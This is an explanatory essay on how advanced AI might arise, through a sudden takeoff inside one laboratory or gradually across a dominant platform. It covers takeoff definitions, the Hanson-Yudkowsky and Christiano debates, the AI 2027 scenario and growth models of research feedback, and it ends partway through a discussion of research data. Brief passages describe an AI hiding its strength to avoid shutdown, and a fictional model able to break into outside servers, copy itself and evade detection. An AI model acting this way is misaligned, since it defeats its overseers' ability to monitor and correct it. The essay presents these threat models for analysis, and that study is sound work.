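# Advanced AI from a sudden takeoff at one laboratory or by gradual emergence across a dominant platform

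## Two pathways and the questions that separate them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive tasks humans routinely do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a concrete target for the next decade. Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. They disagree about how long that period will last, and at least as much about where it will happen.

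In the single-lab pathway, advanced AI arises inside one developer before wide deployment, mainly through AI doing AI research. In the platform pathway, it arises step by step across a large firm's products and draws on that firm's data, computing power and users. The pathways differ in more than speed, although people often argue about them as if speed were the only difference.

### How developers build and use a frontier model

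A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Building one starts with pre-training, in which a neural network practises predicting the next fragment of an enormous body of text, code and images that the developer has collected. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Pre-training also takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train models, run experiments and serve users. More compute has improved models fairly predictably. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* credits these "scaling laws" with attracting heavy investment, and says the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022.

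Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks that a program can mark, such as a maths problem with a known answer or software that must pass tests, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good marks. The data at this stage are tasks and marking schemes, which somebody has to make. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What are we scaling?* (2025), describes a supply chain of companies that create practice environments where a model learns to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel.

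Researchers choose the data, design the network and invent the training methods. They test their ideas on smaller models first, which uses compute long before the final training run.

The developer then serves the model by loading copies of the finished weights onto banks of chips and using them to answer requests. Users first become involved at this stage, bringing revenue and generating deployment data, or records of real use (requests, actions, corrections and outcomes). The developer may train its next model on some of these records, but the model already in service ordinarily learns nothing lasting from them because its weights stay fixed. Continual learning, in which a model acquires lasting skills from experience after its release, would change that.

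A chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so every developer has to split its compute between research and service. Much of the disagreement about the two pathways is over which use matters more.

### What each pathway would look like

A sudden takeoff could begin at a company with a few thousand staff and a very large stock of chips. The company trains a model that is good at programming and running experiments, and sets thousands of copies to work on its own research before selling the model to anyone. The copies write code and test new training methods while human researchers pick the promising results. The next model does the same work better and with less supervision. By now the company would rather use its chips for research than for serving customers, and it may also think its best model is too dangerous to release. As a result, the internal-public gap (the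 difference in ability between its best internal model and the best one the public can use) grows. Some months later, the internal system outperforms every researcher at the company, and competitors have heard rumours of it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a similar course of events.

A sudden takeoff would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (cited as 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence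 far behind. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

In one example of the gradual pathway, a firm that already runs a search engine, an office suite, a phone operating system and a cloud business adds an assistant to each. In the first year the assistant drafts emails and makes many mistakes, which the firm finds through users' corrections. Later versions book travel and reconcile invoices. The firm spends the revenue on more chips. Accountants and engineers hand over longer and longer tasks, and the records of those tasks contain know-how that was never in a textbook. After some years the firm's systems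 can do almost all office work, though perhaps no single model does all of it. On the patchwork AGI hypothesis, general ability could belong to a network of cooperating agents rather than to any one of them. Nobody can name the day AGI arrived, but rivals and regulators could watch most of the process because most of the steps were products.

### Four questions inside one contrast

The two pathways differ in at least four respects: how fast capability grows, whether it jumps or rises continuously, how far one project gets ahead of the others, and whether progress requires wide deployment. The answers to these questions are less closely linked than the two pathways make them seem.

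Researchers define takeoff speed in different ways. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, also describes a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be very disruptive.

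Good's argument gives a reason to expect that a machine could design a better machine, but it leaves the speed open because it includes no estimate of how much harder each further improvement would be. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would need 20. Bostrom modelled a hyperbolic curve, on which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks the record of research in other fields makes such curves implausible, because good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling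 of hardware capacity every two years, held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money as the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold.

The chip example weakens the single-lab pathway less than Thorstad suggests. Moore's law held for those decades because research effort grew fast enough to make up for ideas becoming scarcer, and the single-lab pathway assumes that AI can supply similar growth in research effort. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on the returns to software research (r), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, the feedback loop accelerates, and if it is below 1, the loop fades unless something else sustains it.

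Time matters as well as returns. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote is possible only if the generation time, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. That condition is hard to meet when the loop includes training a new model. But Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches an asymptote, so his result only partly supports the sceptic's case.

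Continuity is separate from speed. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. By this measure, chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years in 2007. Progress can also be very fast without any such jump. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively argues that smooth takeoffs would be faster in calendar time than sharp ones, because people would put AI to work on AI development early rather than only near the end.

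In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found that the word "discontinuity" covered two claims, the "sudden emergence" of AGI and its "explosive aftermath". Sudden emergence means that AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until one jump produces an extremely capable system. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes this as a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it. Explosive aftermath means that capability rises very quickly once AGI exists. Good argued only for an explosive aftermath, since his reasoning begins with an ultraintelligent machine already in place. It would apply equally well if the machine had taken fifty years of small steps to build. Gradual improvement in AI through the 2020s is evidence against sudden emergence, but so far it provides rather little evidence about the aftermath.

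Locality is how far one project's capability runs ahead of everyone else's during takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on this in 2008, doubted that any project would get far ahead, though he thought AI could make the economy double within months. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* attributes the reverse combination to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, with no sudden jump in AI development but a single project that gets massively ahead, and notes that he has several scenarios in mind.

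Fast growth can turn a modest lead into a commanding one without any sudden jump in capability. Suppose a follower always takes six months to match a capability the leader already has. If capability, on some measure, doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64.

The remaining question is whether AI needs deployment to become broadly competent. If a model can acquire broad competence only by doing jobs for real clients, a laboratory that keeps its best system to itself deprives it of the experience it needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* presents the contrary case, in which AI first becomes superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and then invents a learning method so efficient that it no longer needs millions of examples of every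 job. On this view, the world's data would be useful, but a laboratory could manage without most of it. The claim depends on AI research being learnable inside the laboratory. Learning that way is plausible for software and harder to believe for work such as running a hospital.

### Speed crossed with location

Take "fast" to mean months and "slow" to mean many years. Four combinations result, and each has at least a sketch of an example.

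*AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff in a laboratory. The usual mechanism for such a takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better algorithms and data methods alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. A more extreme version needs neither self-improvement nor a large research effort. *AI 2027* imagines millions of person-years of research between today's models and superintelligence, whereas *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that some future type of AI, unlike today's language models, might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research. A small team could do that work before anyone had deployed the technology, even internally.

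A fast takeoff on a platform is the combination people most often overlook. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagined a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of one model work throughout the economy and learn on the job as people do. Unlike people, the copies can pool what they learn, so one model in effect learns every profession at once. Once continual learning worked, widespread use might improve the model's abilities very quickly without further breakthroughs in algorithms.

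A slow takeoff in a laboratory requires only that present conditions last. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, because humans still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. If those tasks resist automation for another fifteen years, AI would keep improving AI inside a few companies, at a pace set by human judgement. The same facts are equally consistent with the early months of a fast takeoff. Anthropic, a leading developer, suggested this possibility in Axios when it said that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

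The slow platform case resembles what Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technology, calls Comprehensive AI Services. As Barnett explains, Drexler expects that before any single system can do a wide range of tasks, separate modular systems will do each of them better. Research would then become another set of services, and improvements would lead to further improvements across the whole economy without any one system rewriting itself. The services need not have one owner, but this becomes the platform pathway if a single firm supplies most of them, which depends on markets as much as on AI.

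A takeoff can also move from one of these combinations to another. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* considers a gradual rise to somewhat below human level, followed by a sharp local jump after some threshold. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe movement in a different direction, in which AI might improve software, then chip design, then chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models, and the production loop has the longest because it requires building new factories. Davidson and colleagues argue that explosions that need the chip loops would start more gradually but could still become very fast.

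### Why the answer matters

Who ends up with power depends heavily on where the takeoff happens. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power within one country or company, and an explosion involving the whole chip industry to spread power across many countries and industries. A platform firm falls between these cases. It needs suppliers and customers, which limits what it can do alone, but it can gain a position that even a cleverer rival could not take away.

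Warning depends on both the speed of a takeoff and its visibility, which the four combinations treat separately. A slow takeoff gives governments time to react and lets developers test each stronger system before the next arrives. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that in a fast takeoff, institutions would face decisions much faster than they were designed to handle. But if a slow takeoff happens out of public view, outsiders may have years to respond and not know how to use them. A fast takeoff on a platform would be visible to every customer but leave almost no time to respond.

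Regulators would need to monitor different things on each pathway. On the single-lab pathway, the decisive events happen before release, so a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale comes too late, and inspectors would need to see internal models and how a company uses its chips. On the platform pathway, the usual concerns of competition authorities matter more, such as who controls the data and whether a rival can reach the same users. Continual learning would complicate both kinds of oversight. Current safety regulation assumes a clean boundary between training and deployment, according to a summary of Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026). A model that keeps learning while in use would remove that boundary, so a model approved in March could be considerably more capable by June.

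## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

The first long argument about locality took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster, and neither claimed to know in which decade it would arrive. They disagreed about whether a single project could produce most of that growth by itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of a second debate, held in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

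### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began with a business plan based on using tools to improve other tools. These improvements can run in a circle, so that better versions of A lead to better versions of B and eventually to better versions of A again. When the circle is short and the links are strong, the whole set can improve fast. Hanson thought such bursts usually ran out quickly. He wrote that no more than three in human history had been large and sustained enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

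He then asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists pitched by UberTool, a firm seeking millions of dollars to push a promising set of tools through such a burst. UberTool would sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements private, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. If the tools are AI models, UberTool is the company in the single-lab pathway that saves its best system for its own research.

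Hanson used Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, as a real example. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood the importance of computers earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on just this kind of self-improvement. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

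Hanson doubted that a few missing ideas explained Engelbart's failure. He thought that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky offered a different explanation based on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's team could improve its members' screens and documents, but not the brains doing the inventing. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the inventor. This is a good reason to treat Engelbart as a weak test of what AI could do, but it doesn't refute Hanson's point about small insights, since a better inventor might still need thousands of them.

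### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

In another post, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins make further wins easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when rivals use common standards, and when firms buy inputs from one another, since suppliers then gain from the winner's success. Early life on Earth was an extreme case, in which one form seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals. Farming and industry spread their gains much more widely, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

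Hanson expected AI to resemble farming and industry in this respect. The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate, collects his reasons. He thought the sizes of insights probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. He also noted that new technologies tend to appear in a wide variety of designs and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Once AI designs converged, developers could trade parts and methods, and a discovery in one place would soon improve systems elsewhere.

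His other reason was what he called content, the stock of knowledge and habits that people have built up over the centuries. At Jane Street he imagined a group of humans with better-designed brains, isolated in a forest. He said the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more content to draw on. A new AI with a clever design would likewise lack content and have to get it from everyone else. On this view, growth could still be very fast, but it would happen across a whole economy of AIs, owners and suppliers that improved together.

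### Yudkowsky's case for a local one

Yudkowsky started from the architecture of the human brain, meaning its basic design rather than what it has learned. He credited this architecture for humans easily outcompeting species that have been around for millions of years longer. A human brain is about four times as big as a chimpanzee's, but he thought most of the difference between the two was in the algorithms. He believed that good architecture comes mostly from deep insights, and that only a handful of these separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. In 2011 he guessed the number was about ten, and allowed that there might be only one or two important ones.

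If insights are what is missing, a small project can win because it does not need much hardware. Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer, maybe even one from 1996. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, had already been asking for money in 2006 to build a self-improving "seed AI".

The next step is a feedback loop in which an AI able to do AI research finds a better algorithm for its own thinking, and the improved AI then looks for the next one. Yudkowsky argued that these gains would mostly stay with the AI that made them. In 2008 nearly every research group had its own design, and he found it hard to picture two such systems exchanging what they knew. Even two AIs with the same design might each form their own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, until their thoughts were effectively in different languages.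 He thought it would be similarly hard to sell a source code improvement to an AI that runs on different code.

The result would be one AI far smarter than anything else. Yudkowsky expected this to happen over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", after which the AI could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

The step from fast improvement to local improvement is the part of this argument most open to objection. It assumed that AI designs would stay as varied as they were in 2008, and Hanson had given a reason to think they wouldn't.

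### The 2013 paper on returns

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the dispute as one about returns on reinvested cognitive work. An AI can use its thinking to create larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more thinking. The key question is how much additional thinking each round produces. The number r, defined earlier, is a later measure of the same thing for software.

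*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* highlights one of the paper's examples, about Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked whether minds that run a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Such minds would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. If thinking were the only thing holding up chip design, they would need about 47 seconds to produce the next generation.

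The example shows that the historical pace of chip progress depends on who is doing the research. But 47 seconds is not a forecast, since somebody still has to build the factory and test the chips, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* accepts that other inputs would dominate at such speeds. The same essay imagines a man who can edit his own brain and takes a year to gain one IQ point. Good's argument left open whether the second point would take him more or less than a year. Treating this as a question about returns clarifies what one would need to measure but doesn't provide the measurement.

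High returns would not make a takeoff local either. If the leader's methods leak within a few weeks, its rivals get much the same returns. Hanson's argument about sharing therefore still applies when the question is framed in terms of returns.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

By 2018 the main spokesman for gradual progress was Paul Christiano. He thought an intelligence explosion very likely but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would come before it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the better one.

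In the same post, he defines a slow takeoff as one in which a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts also quotes a companion condition, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years.

Whether a takeoff is slow or fast depends on how fast AI output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple calculation in which AI can do anything people can do and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced almost nothing, so the total was about 1. With a little growth in human output, the economy therefore doubles over those four years first, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year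 doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. The total has grown by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Doubling times also do not show who owns the growth. World output could double in four years because thousands of firms were using AI, or because one firm was running most of it. Christiano's slow takeoff implies more warning than Yudkowsky's scenario, but it does not by itself imply a platform or a wide spread of power. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

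### The exchange of 2021

*MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* records that Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this on a chat server on 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky thought progress could be smooth on some graph and still take everyone by surprise. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ grows at a constant rate, tripling every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200.

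He also gave two reasons why economic statistics might miss the approach of dangerous AI. Regulators can delay useful products for years, so self-driving cars might work long before the end of the world and still not be on sale. And an AI would have a motive to hide its strength if it expected people to shut it down once they knew.

Much of the exchange concerned the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. The step from chimpanzee to human took evolution a short time and led to mathematics, guns and spaceships, which suggested to Yudkowsky that a modest change in design can open up a huge range of abilities. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for being good at science. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, he argued, so they will normally find a simple change that makes a product ten times better long before it can come as a shock. This reply seems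 fair for valuable abilities that companies know how to look for, but it is weaker for an ability nobody has thought to measure.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that was great at it. He argued that before any system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would have done so in a month. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones and grows if each produces 1.001. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* sides with Christiano here, because programming assistants were already making AI research slightly easier in 2021 without setting off explosive progress. But one would expect AI to help slightly whether such a threshold was near or far away.

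Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky's examples of sudden jumps is the most relevant to locality. He argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, could leap ahead because few people had been spending serious money on the problem. Once AI was attracting hundreds of billions of dollars, he expected competitors to fill such gaps. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that investment would get that high, because he thought regulation would limit the profits. Christiano was closer to right about investment, given how fast the world's stock of AI compute has grown since then.

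### The predictions and what followed

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson's predictions did a little better overall, but that one could argue for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The separate results are more informative than the total.

Yudkowsky turned out to be more right than Hanson in two early disputes about method. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a database as millions of logical statements, while Yudkowsky dismissed it as bogus. Language models now do almost everything better than Cyc. Hanson also thought that scans of human brains, running as software, were slightly more likely to arrive first than hand-coded AI, but such scans look as distant now as they did in 2008.

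Yudkowsky was wrong about the importance of scale. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network much larger than would have been practical to train without graphics chips. Over the next eight years, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky later attributed this growth to researchers not being clever enough to manage with less. Nobody has built anything close to a frontier model on a desktop, though he may be right that it is possible in principle. The reliance on scale so far is strong evidence against a takeoff in somebody's basement, but much weaker evidence against one at a company with a hundred thousand chips, which is the version people now worry about.

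The evidence on data partly supports each side. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned to play at a superhuman level in days without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky took it as proof that centuries of expertise could count for little. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without content. Language models, which are far more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written, so Hanson was right that content would matter. However, he had expected the need for content to tie each project to the rest of the economy, and developers have instead been able to collect an enormous amount of it and train on it in bulk. They cannot collect the unwritten knowledge inside firms and professions that way, and his argument still has force there.

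It is harder to judge who was right about generality. Yudkowsky has said that models such as GPT-3, with a simple design and a wide range of skills, were even further toward his side of the debate than he had argued. The retrospective found no clear statement of that prediction in the debate. It did find his claim that a few big insights would be enough, which it contrasts with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred small things. Some readers objected that the retrospective attributes positions to Hanson that he would not have accepted.

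Hanson did best on whether AI projects could copy each other's methods. The obstacle that was supposed to keep improvements inside one project, that different systems would in effect think in different languages, has largely gone. Most developers now use one type of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text alike. Engineers adapt language models to handle pictures without great difficulty, and they can even merge two image generators derived from the same model by averaging their weights.

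Several developers have also reached the frontier together, as a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky happened to show. In his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, though he also described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

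Yudkowsky won, since the result came sooner than the gradualist Christiano had expected, but two rival laboratories announced gold-medal scores within days of each other in July 2025, and OpenAI claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that Google and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five problems. Neither solved the sixth and usually hardest problem, which Christiano had given an AI less than a 4 percent chance of solving.

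All of this happened while people still did most of the research and often published it. UberTool planned to publish almost nothing. Hanson listed leaks among the conditions that hold a leader back, so his own argument implies a larger gap if the leading developers become secretive and their AI systems make most of the discoveries.

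## AI 2027: one company automates its own research

*AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that keeps its best AI systems for its own research, much as UberTool planned to do with its tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with four co-authors, including the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They made the story detailed so that readers could later check how closely reality had followed it.

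The group centred the story on 2027 because it seemed the most likely year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about an 80% chance that things go more slowly.

### OpenBrain from 2025 to 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments but excludes the gains from using more chips, which they credit with about half of all AI progress.

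| Date in the story | Best internal system | Multiplier | Best OpenBrain system on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

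In late 2025, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to help with AI research. The model solves well-specified programming problems very quickly but does badly at long tasks, so it needs close management. OpenBrain starts selling Agent-1 in early 2026, after several competitors have matched the older model OpenBrain was offering.

By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments. About three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists are still better at "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Each researcher now manages a team of AI copies. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to break into outside servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, and OpenBrain decides not to release it, the first time it has held back a model. The company loses little by this, since it would rather concentrate on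 its own research. Chinese spies steal the model's weights in February.

Thousands of Agent-2 copies then help make two advances that lead to Agent-3. One lets a model carry its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than written notes. The other is a training loop. OpenBrain gets better answers from a model by letting it think for a long time or by running many copies on the same problem. It then trains a new model to give answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the new model.

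Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 treats as equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Between March and June, OpenBrain uses the copies to build exercises that train Agent-3 in research taste and in working as part of a large team, and algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast as it would be without AI. Overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, because the supply of chips is growing at its ordinary rate. Most of the human researchers can no longer contribute much, but removing all of them would still halve the pace.

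In July, American competitors release systems close to the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its internal model, and announces that it has achieved AGI. By September it has Agent-4, each copy of which is better at AI research than any human. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. The story then splits into two endings. The company either slows down or races on and has superintelligence by December 2027.

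OpenBrain's lead over China grows when measured in algorithmic progress, even though it shrinks in calendar time. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and only two months behind in August 2027, partly because of the stolen weights. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain's six months equal nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the summer of 2027, as the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, two months equal between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

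### How the forecasters chose the dates

The last stages of the story rest on a separate calculation. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out four milestones: the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher and finally artificial superintelligence. For each step, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work.

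Kokotajlo and Lifland thought, for example, that humans would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. The multiplier is 25 at the start of this step, which would cut the 19 years to nine months, and 250 at the end, which would cut them to less than one month. Their simulation raises the multiplier gradually between those values, and their median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

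Humans working without AI would need almost 120 years in total to complete all three steps, starting from the superhuman coder. OpenBrain completes them in nine months.

Few of these figures have much data behind them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for the 19 years runs from 2.3 years to 380, and the range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million. They estimated the multiplier of 25 mostly from surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, they gave a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They later added a note that the forecast depends substantially on intuitive judgement. The calculation is still useful because it shows that a sceptic has to dispute either how much work remains or how much AI will speed it up.

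### A model of the feedback loop

A simple growth model shows why the multiplier might keep rising. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much capability a developer can get from a given stock of chips, and let R be research effort. Software then grows at the rate

g = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much adding research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

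While a fixed number of people do the research, R stays the same and growth slows as A rises. If AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives g = A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and software first doubles in four months. If r is 1.5, then β is two thirds, and each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 26 percent. Each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the first four take 4, 3.2, 2.5 and 2.0 months. Software is 18 times as good as at the start after a year and a thousand times as good after about 17 months. The equation gives an infinite value at a little over 19 months.

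Halving r to 0.75 makes β four thirds. Each doubling then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, and the first three take 4, 5.0 and 6.3 months. Software is less than six times as good after a year, and a thousandfold improvement takes almost twelve years. The first four months would look much the same in both cases, so it would be hard to tell from a fast start which case a company is in.

No real company would reach the infinite value, because every program has some limit to its efficiency. *AI 2027* gives an example in which AI makes algorithmic research a hundred times as fast. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 might then halve every four days or so, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. Training new models also takes time, as Ord pointed out. Very fast takeoffs became less likely when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added training runs to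 their own, more elaborate model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The simple model counts only researchers as research effort. AI research also needs experiments, which need chips, and in a software explosion the number of chips hardly grows. If a company has a million brilliant AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas, most of them will be waiting to run experiments.

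Kokotajlo and Lifland made a large allowance for this. They divided research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. A superhuman coder might program about a hundred times as fast, but the experiments would take as long as before, and somebody would still have to interpret the results. If programming took up half the time, making it instantaneous would only double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached a multiplier of 5 by counting other benefits, such as concentrating the chips on the best projects.

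Whether that allowance is large enough depends on how easily researchers can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can make up for scarce chips by adding researchers, although each addition helps less than the last. Below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps progress however many researchers the company adds. The feedback loop would then weaken as progress approached the cap, even if r had started well above 1.

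Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They did it in two ways and got opposite answers. Their baseline estimate compared research staff with total research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it per researcher that the elasticity came out at about 2.6. This would mean that researchers and compute are good substitutes and that scarce chips need not stop an explosion.

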